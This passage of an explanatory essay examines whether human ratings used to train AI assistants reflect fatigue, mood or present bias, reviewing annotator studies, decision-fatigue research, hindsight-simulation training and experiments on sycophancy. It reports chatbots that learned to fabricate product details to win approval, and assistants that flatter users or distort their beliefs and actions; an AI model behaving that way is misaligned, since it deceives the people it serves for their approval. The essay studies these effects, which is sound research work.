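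Two of the three students also gave longer runs of the same label over time, as people might if they had stopped reading carefully. The researchers suspect fatigue and exam pressure, since some of the worst batches fell near the end of a term, but they measured neither. All three students sped up, but mostly before agreement fell. Harder tweets don't seem to explain the drop either, because agreement was about the same for short and long tweets.

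Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labeled a tweet within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The gap could arise because people's standards drift from day to day, or because students who labeled a tweet at nearly the same time were sitting together and talking about it. The comparison is also between different people, so it can't show how much any one student changed.

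Other studies follow individual annotators. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records of 2,571 crowd workers who each labeled 200 images in a row. They were right 94.9% of the time on average, but some became noticeably more or less accurate during the session. One improved at first, was nearly perfect for a long stretch, then got worse in the second half before partly recovering. The paper's simulations use this worker and two others, chosen because their accuracy had drifted, so the three aren't typical. *Minority Reports* (2025) reports that annotators' accuracy also varies with how long they have worked without a rest.

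Images have correct labels, so a drop in accuracy means more mistakes. Preference labels are harder to interpret, because a tired rater who switches to the shorter of two answers may have judged carelessly or may really prefer the short one when she is tired.

There is even less evidence on mood. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulates annotators whose performance changes with mood and fatigue over the day. Its author found no research on how annotators' performance varies, so the simulation's baseline values are assumptions, and its mood effect comes from general research on productivity.

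Results from the antithesis study hint that ratings can depend on the day. One annotator called 5.6% of recent examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labeled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so tiredness during a session cannot explain the increase. The annotator may have been in a worse mood, or may have become more sensitive to the construction after the researchers analyzed the first batch. The hidden repeats gave only faint evidence of this change, with two of the annotator's 80 repeated labels switching to "annoying" and none switching away from it.

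Raters may also change their labels because they have learned something. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people label the same texts before and after the main task to see how practice affected their judgments. If practice helps, the later label is better, and a developer who treated the change as noise would give the earlier label too much weight.

### Judges and nurses

Many more studies test whether a long run of decisions wears people down and changes what they decide, an effect known as decision fatigue. The best known, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), examined parole hearings in Israel. Judges ruled in the prisoner's favor about 65% of the time at the start of a session. The share then fell to nearly zero and returned to about 65% after a food break. The data covered more than 1,000 decisions by eight judges, according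 to Columbia Business School's *how extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking*.

The low point is based on little data. National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more so after lunch* notes that sessions varied in length, so few cases came at the end of the longest ones, and on most days the rate did not fall to zero. If prisoners with weaker cases tended to come later in a session, approvals would fall even if the judges never tired, but Danziger and colleagues regarded the order as effectively random. Their critics mainly argued that they had overestimated the effect. An unpublished replication found a weaker effect, and later studies of courts have had mixed results.

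Research outside the courts has often found decision fatigue. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, most about healthcare. One of the 23 analyzed 605,835 earnings forecasts and found that financial analysts were less accurate when they issued many in a day.

But few of these studies had a method of analysis fixed in advance, which leaves researchers free to pick whichever pattern looks like fatigue. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) fixed their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the data. They studied 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care.

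In the afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift took calls from the same queue as nurses who had just started. The first group had worked for 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, while the second had worked for little more than half an hour and handled about four. The tired nurses did not fall back on their usual rating more often or play it safe by giving more urgent ratings, as would be expected if fatigue mattered. The researchers also found no difference between calls taken before and after a break. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

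In an earlier pilot with 203,100 calls, Andersson and colleagues had also compared ratings by time of day. They found a pattern resembling decision fatigue but distrusted it because different kinds of patients call at different hours. The same problem affects any attempt to detect tired raters from time stamps alone, unless raters receive items in random order.

This is the strongest test of decision fatigue described here, and it makes a large general effect unlikely. It doesn't rule out an effect on paid raters, who have less at stake than a nurse on the phone with a patient and may put in less effort as they tire. It also has little bearing on the student, whose fatigue changes what she needs as well as how well she judges it. The nurses were judging what other people needed, so fatigue could only affect the quality of their judgment.

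### Different raters with the same record

Repeated labels can show how unstable a person's ratings are, but not why. Consider four raters who each judge the same set of pairs on two different days:

| Rater | How she chooses | Labels that match |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes inattentive | Has a favorite in every pair and picks it 80% of the time | 68% |
| Often indifferent | Has a firm preference in 36% of pairs and picks at random in the rest | 68% |
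| Affected by her state | Always picks the full answer when rested and the short one when tired, and is tired one day in five | 68% |
| Present-biased | Always picks the short answer because the effort of reading is immediate | 100% |

Each of the first three raters would have matched the memory study's result, though for the third, 68% is an average, because on any two days her labels either all match or all differ. The fourth would pass every test of stability because her bias affects both labels equally, yet her labels may be the worst guide to what she needs. Having a rater judge the same answer twice in this way is not a revision design, because neither label is a plan.

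A developer with several repeats from each session could at least look for the third rater's pattern. When she is tired, her labels all change toward the short answer, while the inattentive and indifferent raters' labels change independently from pair to pair. A group of changes on the same day would point to something about that day, though not necessarily fatigue. Collecting repeats would be cheap; Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

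They also tested whether personal characteristics predict who is inconsistent, but age, education, politics, personality and the other traits they examined explained almost nothing. None of these traits describes a rater's state while she was rating, so the result leaves open how much of the inconsistency comes from changes of state.

Raters can be inconsistent even if they never get tired or hungry. Haldar and Hockenmaier had language models judge the same conversations three times with identical instructions. The most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases, because these models generate text partly at random.

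### When noise averages out

Inconsistencies cancel out when developers collect enough labels, provided that raters' errors are independent and don't favor one kind of answer. Suppose 64% of raters have no preference between two answers and pick at random, and the other 36% prefer the first. The first answer gets 68% of the labels, so the reward model correctly ranks it higher.

Even then, the size of the gap between the scores is unreliable. In this example it is 0.75. If only 32% of raters had no preference, it would be 1.66, even though no rater would like the first answer any more strongly. This matters whenever an assistant has to weigh a gain on one kind of question against a loss on another.

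Haldar and Hockenmaier tested whether models could tell if summaries matched their source articles. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy from 69.8% to 72.3% for one model and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen 3. This removed some random errors but not the ones that a model made every time. When the researchers switched off the randomness, each model always gave the same verdict, but accuracy fell slightly.

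In PluriHarms, raters were about equally inconsistent on two reworded prompts, but their differences averaged out for only one of them. For the first, which asked how to find weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3. For the second, which asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, 24% did so, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Asking more people would make these averages more precise but would not close the gap for the second prompt.

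A rater in a bad mood may score every answer ten points lower, but this doesn't affect which of two answers she says is better. If fatigue makes her prefer short answers, however, it does affect the comparison. When many raters share that shift, it enters the reward model, and collecting more labels doesn't remove it.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent raters' scores are skewed in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. The researchers also simulated majority votes by groups of five raters. They report that leaving out the inconsistent raters changes the verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In their detailed counts, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent raters voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent ones did.

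Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency by comparing how much a person's scores varied across different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts she had rated. This is different from checking whether she gives the same item the same score twice. Most people's scores varied less within a theme, so they were not arbitrary. But the measure counts a person as consistent if she gives every prompt about self-harm a 95, and may count her as inconsistent if she carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones. Strict raters may also look consistent only because scores near the top of the scale have little room to vary. Selecting raters by this measure makes the verdicts stricter, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it produces a better reward model.

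## Ratings given at once and ratings given later

Several research teams have compared people's immediate opinion of an assistant with their later opinion, or with how things turned out. These comparisons can capture what happens after someone follows an answer, which showing a rater the same two answers twice cannot. The immediate opinion often doesn't match the later opinion or the outcome, but this alone doesn't show that people overvalue whatever pleases them now.

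Suppose the student approves of the short answer at eleven at night but rates it poorly after the exam. At least four things could explain the change:

- *New information.* She has found out that the exam covered the topic.
- *A changed state.* She is rested now, and reading the full explanation no longer seems like much effort.
- *Present bias.* At eleven she gave the exam too little weight compared with the effort of reading.
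- *Reinterpretation.* She did badly, and now remembers the answer as less clear than it was.

Her later rating isn't always the better guide. If she was rested but present-biased, the full explanation was better for her, and her later rating corrects a mistake. If she was tired and had no bias, the short answer was better, but she may misjudge this later. Suppose that after a good night's sleep she remembers the effort as 7.2, halfway between what it is when she is tired (8.4) and when she is rested (6). Since the benefit was 8, she will then wrongly think the full explanation would have been better by 0.8.

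### Simulating what happens after the advice

A hindsight rating is one that a person gives after the consequences of an answer are known or have been simulated. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces hindsight simulation, a way to train assistants on such ratings without waiting for real consequences.

The main test used a shopping chatbot. The chatbot has a table listing eight features for each of three products, such as televisions. The customer can't see the features and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. In training, a large language model (Llama-3.1-70B) plays the customer. It consults the chatbots of two stores, decides what to buy, and labels one store's service as better.

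In ordinary training, the label comes right after the conversation. In hindsight simulation, a language model first supplies the outcome, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution, and then the label is given. The researchers collected 11,000 labels for each kind of task and used them to train smaller models, some with a reward model and reinforcement learning, others with DPO.

They scored each customer's outcome as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. When they trained one chatbot on immediate labels with reinforcement learning, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average outcome was −0.71. When they trained it on hindsight labels, satisfaction was 0.41 and the average outcome was 0.18.

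The chatbots trained on immediate labels learned to make things up. One recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although its table did not specify that set's resolution. A chatbot can earn a good immediate rating by giving good advice or by raising false hopes, but false hopes don't help once the customer knows the outcome, because the chatbot can't change the simulated television's resolution. For the same reason, the simulation need not be very accurate. When a much smaller model simulated the outcomes, the average was still 0.12.

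The method can miss bad advice when customers learn only about the product they bought. In one conversation, a chatbot trained this way mentioned only a $950 dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the customer bought it. A $770 model also had adjustable racks, but a customer who never hears about it has no reason to complain.

No person supplied the training labels, so a human rater's tiredness or temptation cannot explain why immediate labels led to worse advice. The researchers compared the language model with people in ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people, and the model chose the same store as the majority every time. But a majority vote hides differences between individuals, so this check cannot show whether the model imitates the effects of a rater's state.

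### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two of their chatbots on 200 people, who each went on one imaginary shopping trip. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate labels and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and these choices determined the regret rate.

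| | Trained on immediate labels | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can miss bad advice, but not evidence of present bias. Customers learned something important between the two ratings, and a time-consistent person who had been misled would also have lowered her rating.

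Suppose customers give a 5 if the product suits them and a 1 if it doesn't. If they believe the chatbot and think a product is 70% likely to be suitable, their first ratings average 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8. If only 40% of the products turn out to be suitable, their second ratings average 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. These figures are close to the real ones, and the calculation doesn't depend on how customers weigh the present against the future.

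The average drop shows that the customers' expectations were wrong. If they had trusted the chatbot exactly as much as it deserved, good and bad surprises would have balanced out, as they nearly did for the hindsight-trained chatbot. Strack and Taubinsky's definition of time consistency requires correct expectations, so these customers would strictly fail it, even though they were mistaken about the televisions rather than about how much the future matters.

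Other details of the study point away from both present bias and changes of state. The median participant finished in just under five minutes, which left little time for anyone's state to change. The experimenters assigned the requirements, so no product offered an immediate pleasure to weigh against a later drawback. Liang and colleagues also assume in their theory that customers discount the future at a steady rate, which rules out present bias. Any gap between immediate and hindsight ratings in that theory comes from false beliefs.

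People may still reinterpret the conversation, because a bad purchase may make all of it seem worse. People who bought nothing are a natural comparison group. They learned nothing between their two ratings, so any drop in their ratings could not be due to the outcome.

This design would not reveal whether some customers were present-biased, just as information that arrives between a plan and a choice can hide present bias in a revision design. A simulated outcome might not correct the bias either, because it can correct a rater's beliefs about a benefit without making the benefit immediate. Suppose that at eleven the student reads a convincing simulation of how much the full explanation would help her in the exam. The exam is still in the future, so with a β of 0.7 she still prefers the short answer. If she rates the answers after the real exam, the effort is no longer immediate, but her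 state and her memory may also have changed.

### What approval clicks reward

People who use a deployed assistant give most of their feedback before they know how things will turn out. Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, has published evidence on which conversations they approve of. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could weaken people's own judgment. They counted three kinds of risk:

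- *Distorted beliefs*, for example when the assistant confirms that someone is the victim of a conspiracy.
- *Distorted value judgments*, for example when it declares a user's partner "toxic" and the user accepts the verdict.
- *Distorted actions*, for example when it writes a message to an ex-partner that the user sends word for word.

Severe cases of distorted beliefs, the most common kind, made up fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations sampled.

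To study approval, the researchers used more than 500,000 other interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations did on average.

The pattern changed when there were signs that the harm had happened. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words or adopted its value judgments in ways that seemed to conflict with their own values. In many of these conversations, users expressed regret, such as by saying "it wasn't me" about a message the assistant had drafted. But approval was still above average when users had come to believe something false, and most of those users gave no sign that they had discovered the mistake.

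New information would explain this contrast well. People who saw a message backfire disapproved of it, while people who still believed in the conspiracy had no reason to. But other causes are possible. Someone might send an angry message for the immediate relief, which would be present bias. She might also send it because she is furious that evening and then be calmer the next day, which would be a changed state. Or, after a rejection, she might decide that a message she had liked was never really hers.

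The data cannot separate these causes, because they come from different conversations rather than from one person's earlier and later ratings. Sharma and colleagues also point out that a rating applies to a whole conversation, that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply, and that people who choose to leave ratings may differ from other users. The language model that classified the conversations sometimes made mistakes, and the researchers could detect regret only if a user mentioned it in the same conversation. They suggest that high approval may reflect short-term preferences or a lasting wish to defer to someone else.

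A tendency in users' clicks does not necessarily carry over to a reward model. The researchers had a language model draft 3,600 prompts, kept the 360 most likely to elicit replies that weaken people's judgment, and generated 32 replies to each. They then selected the replies that a standard Anthropic reward model scored highest. This barely changed the share of harmful replies, so the reward model did not reproduce the users' apparent preference for them or correct for it.

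### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a further reward signal. The company still considered these clicks useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It wrote that clicks can favor agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse.

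OpenAI's tests before the release had the same weakness. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company went ahead, a decision it later called wrong. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

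"Short-term" could mean several things. People may enjoy praise at first and then realize that the assistant praises everyone, which is new information. They may want comfort on a bad day and criticism on a good one. They may also know that criticism would help them but find it unpleasant to read now, as in present bias. OpenAI did not publish earlier and later ratings from the same users, so we can't tell from its account which of these mattered. It also changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, so it's unclear how much of the flattery came from the clicks.

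### Do people fare worse with the flattery they prefer?

Experiments can test flattery more directly by randomly assigning people to a flattering or a less flattering assistant. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

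People who talked to the flattering assistant felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In the two experiments with imaginary conflicts, willingness to make amends fell by 28% and 21%. Yet across the experiments, people rated the flattering answers 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the assistant.

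Because the experimenters assigned people at random, differences in how tired or upset they were beforehand should even out. But flattery may itself improve people's mood, which may raise their ratings. False beliefs are another likely cause, since participants often described the flattering assistants as "objective" or "honest." Someone who mistakes flattery for an impartial verdict can rate it highly without being present-biased. Nobody gave a second rating after the conflict had played out, so we don't know whether people would have changed their minds.

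They also measured people's intentions rather than how they fared. In the imaginary conflicts, online commenters had agreed that the person was in the wrong, so we can reasonably treat less willingness to apologize as a bad result. The real conflicts had no such verdict, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. The comparison assistant disapproved of what people had done, which may have made some of them too willing to apologize.

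Two other studies found less reason for concern. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had people discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails with an AI assistant. They told some versions of the assistant to flatter people and others to put accuracy first. On a test of factual questions in which a simulated user kept pushing back, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the most flattering version 8.7%. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the flattering versions above the ordinary one. Their final emails were about equally good whichever version they used, so there was no sign that preferring a less accurate assistant made their work worse.

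In the experiments in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the ordinary assistant was measurably sycophantic, but using it still made people more accurate on average when a question had a correct answer. The paper found little evidence that users' choices push developers toward more harmful flattery. It concedes that the results may be worse where people's identities are involved, as in politics.

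Only one of these studies followed people's ratings over time. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none, for three weeks. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day and rated each conversation afterward. Users of the flattering assistant rated it more helpful than the other users rated theirs throughout the study, and felt increasingly understood by it.

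People with the flattering assistant were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they did not spend less time with others. The lower satisfaction was associated with feeling almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives. Part of the difference may therefore come from people comparing their friends with the assistant, even if the friends behaved as before.

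Asking these users again after three weeks would not have revealed a problem, because they still liked the flattering assistant. Present bias could produce such steady approval if each conversation felt good at once and satisfaction fell later. Users may also not have linked the assistant to their lower social satisfaction, in which case they lacked information. Or they may have been willing to give up 0.19 points of social satisfaction to feel understood. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three assistants and choose one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6%, who tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice, so at least some users seem to have known what they were choosing between.

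### When people use more and benefit less

Developers and online platforms also learn from behavior, such as how long people stay. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how this can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare. It compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take them away.

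In their model, a person has an impulsive system and a reflective one, and looks at a series of items such as videos. After each item, there is a chance p that it hooks the impulsive system, so that she moves on to the next without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective system decides whether to stay. It loses interest at some point, remaining interested after each item with probability q. While it is interested, an item is worth v on average, and afterward nothing. Each item also takes time that she could have spent on something worth W. On average,

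items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items she wants to see, and the second covers those she sees only because she is hooked. The reflective system foresees all this, and she stays away altogether if she expects her welfare to be negative. With v at 2 and W at 1, the formulas give:

| Content | p | q | Items viewed | Welfare |
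|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0 | 2/3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hooks her half the time | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hooks her two-thirds of the time | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4 | 0 |
| Hooks her three-quarters of the time | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

Starting from the original content, a platform could raise the user's viewing from two items to three by making the content more interesting, which raises her welfare to 3, or by making it harder to stop, which lowers her welfare to 1. Her visit is the same length in both cases. If the platform keeps increasing only how often the content hooks her, it will see viewing rise to four items, at which point she gets nothing out of her visits. She quits if the platform goes one step further.

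Content that hooks people may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad for them. Even when nothing is addictive, engagement can be a misleading measure of value, as when people watch a long series of instructional videos although a short one would have been enough. An assistant could similarly increase engagement without being more helpful by stretching its help over many messages.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several things a platform could measure besides engagement:

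- *Satisfaction after visits of different lengths.* In their model, longer visits eventually go with lower satisfaction if p is above q, and with higher satisfaction if q is above p.
- *How many people visit at all.* If a change lengthens visits but drives some people away, the content may be hooking those who remain.
- *What happens after a break.* People who leave as soon as the platform interrupts them were probably staying on impulse.
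- *How much time people say they want to spend.* The difference between this and the time they actually spend gives an estimate of p.

A break does not reveal every kind of short-sightedness. It works in this model because it gives the reflective system a chance to decide. But the student with a β of 0.7 is already thinking about her choice. If the assistant makes her wait a minute before giving her the short answer, reading the full explanation will still require immediate effort when the minute is over, so she will still ask for the short one.

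Asking people how much time they want to spend has the same problem as a revision design. Suppose someone says in the morning that she wants to watch two videos that night, then watches three. A platform would infer that she was hooked, with a p of 1/2. But she might have had a more tiring day than she expected and sensibly decided to watch one more. A recommender trained on people's stated ideals instead of their clicks would follow the morning plan in both cases.

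## How rating differs from choosing in the field, and a study that could separate the two causes

Economists who study present bias in the field look at choices such as when to file taxes or how much to save, and the people who make those choices live with the results. A paid rater who scores an answer written for a student does not live with the results, because the student is the one who takes the exam.

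The rater does face one immediate burden, the work of judging. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) both model annotators as weighing pay against effort. Adding present bias to such a model is simple, because the effort comes now and the pay comes later. Suppose reading two answers carefully takes a rater 2 units of effort and protects 2.5 units of future pay. With a β of 1, he reads carefully. With a β of 0.7, the pay counts for only 1.75, so he skims. He would also skim without present bias if he were so tired that careful reading took 2.8 units of effort. The two causes are therefore as hard to tell apart in his effort as in the student's choice.

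Raters who skim may favor the longer answer. A user who picks the short answer avoids reading the long one, but a rater is supposed to read both, so he saves work by judging on appearances instead. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a public site where the French government collects votes on chatbots' answers, and warns that some visitors may not read both answers carefully and that longer or more confident answers may win even when their information is no better. Present bias could therefore lead raters to push an assistant toward longer answers while leading users to push it toward shorter ones.

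Ratings also don't involve different delays. On the French site, both answers appear at the same moment, so nobody chooses between an answer for tonight and an answer for next week. The experiments on food and work revealed present bias through that kind of choice. Raters also have less at stake, since a taxpayer who misses a deadline may owe a penalty, while a rater usually loses little by labeling carelessly. And developers often give raters guidelines on what counts as a better answer. A rater who follows an instruction to prefer thorough answers will choose the full explanation whatever his β is.

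In other ways, ratings are easier to work with than field choices. An economist can't make someone face the same tax deadline twice, once rested and once tired, but a developer can show a rater the same two answers again, decide at random when he sees them, and record how long he has been working. The developer can also measure how much the rater reads. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded people's gaze and mouse position about ten times a second while they judged chatbots' answers. Raters can also judge answers to their own questions, as they did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

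Developers seldom use these advantages. Ghafouri and colleagues chose their two datasets because the more widely used ones lack the repeated items, varied wordings or time records that such checks require. Existing labels are therefore worse evidence about present bias than most field data, but a developer could collect much better ones.

### Choosing for someone else

A paid rater's distance from the consequences could be an advantage if people are less present-biased when they choose for others. The best evidence is in *Is Generosity Time-Inconsistent?* (Kölle and Wenner, 2021), which reports a version of the experiment on dividing unpleasant work between two dates. The 240 participants used a code table to turn eight-letter strings into numbers, which took a little over half a minute per string. They divided these tasks between the dates in advance and again on the first working day, each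 time once for themselves and once for another participant.

When scheduling their own work, people assigned 4.9% more tasks to the earlier date if they chose in advance than if they chose on the day, which gives a β of about 0.91. When they scheduled the other participant's work, the difference was 1.2% and β was about 0.97, which is reliably higher than the β for their own work but not reliably different from 1.

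Kölle and Wenner also had people divide tasks between themselves and the other participant. In those decisions, the two βs were no longer distinguishable, and people were no more selfish about work due that day than about work due a week later. This may be closer to a rater's position, since careful reading is work he does for someone else's benefit. A person's β in one kind of decision also didn't predict his β in the other, so a developer couldn't measure raters' present bias in their own affairs and assume it carries over to their labels.

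Brain scans give some support to the idea that present bias is stronger when people choose for themselves than when they choose for others. *What Do I Want and When Do I Want It* (Albrecht, Volz and colleagues, 2013) describes earlier studies in which brain areas linked to emotion and reward responded more strongly to immediate rewards than to delayed ones. The pattern was absent when people chose for a stranger. But according to Kölle and Wenner, the one earlier experiment that directly compared present bias for oneself and for others found no overall difference in what people chose.

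Other experiments have had mixed results. Ifcher and Zarghamee, in *Behavioral Economic Phenomena in Decision-Making for Others*, had 190 students choose between earlier and later payments, and found weak signs of present bias whether the money was for themselves or for another student. Students' choices also contradicted one another more often when they chose for others, perhaps because they paid less attention. *Decisions for Others Become Less Impulsive the Further Away They Are* found that people were more patient when choosing for more distant relatives. In *Other People's Money*, 41 people chose the later reward 80% of the time for themselves and 75% for someone else.

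*(Im)patience by Proxy* (de Oliveira, 2020) reports the most informative of the contrary results. Students came to the laboratory with a friend and divided an hour of pointless typing between that day and a session six weeks later. When moving a minute between sessions left the total work unchanged, they chose to do about 39 of their own 60 minutes right away. But they gave another person 2.1 fewer minutes of immediate work than they gave themselves. They seem to have been trying to choose what that person would want, in the mistaken belief that other people are less patient. When they could see how patient a friend claimed to be, the gap between their choices for the friend and for themselves shrank to about zero, although that change was not statistically reliable.

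This does not contradict the finding about present bias. Everyone made all their choices on one day, and one of the two work dates was always immediate, so the choices can't separate β from ordinary patience. They do suggest another way that labels could come to favor quick relief. A rater with no present bias may mark the short answer as better because he assumes that students are impatient. His label would then reflect his opinion of users, and a developer could change it by telling him more about them.

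Using paid raters probably reduces the effect of present bias, though the evidence comes mainly from one experiment with encoding tasks. Their ratings can't be used to measure the user's β or to tell whether she is tired. Both require choices made by the person who reads the answer and benefits from it.

### Crossing tiredness with timing

A study could recruit students who need to learn some statistics and let each choose between an easy answer and a full explanation. They would have to read the one they chose, and would take a paid quiz on the topic some weeks later. The experimenter would randomly vary two things.

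The first is tiredness. Half of the students would do an hour of tedious labeling before choosing, and the others would rest for an hour. An hour is a reasonable starting point because annotators in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) began to show signs of fatigue after about that long. The second is timing. Half of each group would choose an answer to read right away, and half would choose one to read in a week. The delay between reading and the quiz would be the same for everyone. Students choosing for the next week would know that a coin toss would decide whether they do an hour of the same labeling before that week's reading.

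Each student would make only one choice, and it would be certain to count. This would avoid the weakness Reddinger found in experiments where each decision has only a small chance of taking effect. It would also prevent students from sticking to an earlier choice out of a sense of duty, as some of the Amsterdam office workers seem to have done.

The earlier example of an easy answer that is better by 1 now and worse by 1.5 later shows what to expect. For an answer to read now, its advantage is θ − 1.5β. For next week, β multiplies both parts and the student doesn't yet know her θ, so the advantage is β times (average θ − 1.5). The Bradley-Terry formula turns these advantages into shares:

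| Cause | Now, rested | Now, tired | Now, average | For next week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias only (β = 0.5, θ = 1) | 56% | 56% | 56% | 44% |
| State only (β = 1, θ = 1 or 1.75) | 38% | 56% | 47% | 47% |
| Both (β = 0.7, θ = 1 or 1.75) | 49% | 67% | 58% | 48% |

(The figures are the share choosing the easy answer.)

If students have only present bias, delay changes their choice and tiredness does not. If they have only state-dependent preferences, tiredness changes their choice, and delay makes no difference once the experimenter averages over rested and tired students. An experimenter who tested only tired students would find a drop from 56% to 47% in the second row and could easily mistake it for present bias.

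A 2007 study by Badger and colleagues, summarized by the British Psychological Society, combined state and timing in this way. People taking buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, put a price on an extra dose both when they were craving the drug and when they were not. During a craving, the median price for an immediate dose was $75. The researchers concluded that people underestimate a craving when they are not having one, which is projection bias.

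### What could blur the result

Projection bias would also affect the study of students. With an α of 0.5, a student who chooses for next week expects a θ halfway between her present one and the true average of 1.375. If state is the only other cause, 42% of rested students and 52% of tired ones would choose the easy answer for next week, instead of 47% of both. If the study has equal numbers of rested and tired students, the average is still 47%, so projection bias would not create a false effect of delay. A gap between the two groups' choices for next week would be a sign of projection bias.

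The coin toss is there so that students expect the same mix of states next week as the experimenter creates today. Without it, students might correctly expect to be tired only one day in four. Then 42% would choose the easy answer for next week, compared with 47% for now, and this drop would look like mild present bias.

A more serious problem is that the comparison of averages relies on the Bradley-Terry formula being close to a straight line, which is true only when the gaps are small. The student with occasional exams in the earlier example chose the short answer 59% of the time on the night itself. If she chose a week ahead, without knowing whether she would have an exam, she would go by the short answer's average advantage of −0.2 and choose it 45% of the time. That drop is slightly larger than the one in the first row of the table, even though she has no present bias. Randomly assigning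 tiredness does not help, because the exam is a different state that the experimenter neither controls nor sees.

Tired students may also choose more carelessly. If tiredness halved the effect of every difference in value on their choices and changed nothing else, the share choosing the easy answer would rise from 38% to 44%. This kind of carelessness can move a share toward 50% but not past it. A majority for the easy answer among tired students would therefore be better evidence that their preferences had changed.

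Response times could help with the exam problem. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) derives a way to weight anonymous choices by how long people took, to estimate the average strength of preference. This improves on pooling choices and times. But the method assumes that people decide once their leaning toward one answer reaches a threshold. That threshold might be lower when people are tired, so the experimenter would need to estimate it separately for rested and tired students.

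### Asking for a price

Asking students to name a price removes the need for the Bradley-Terry formula. Augenblick and Rabin's experiment on working for wages is a good model. The experimenter would write two versions of an explanation that teach equally well, but make one harder to read, for example with long sentences and no headings. A student would get the easy version unless she accepted a payment to read the hard one. She would name her price twice, once a week ahead and once on the day. The payment would arrive six months later, so it would be in the future both times.

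Let c be the extra effort of the hard version on a given day, measured in dollars of the later payment. In advance, β multiplies both the effort and the payment, so she asks for the average of c. On the day, β multiplies only the payment, so she asks for c/β. Therefore

β = price in advance / average price on the day

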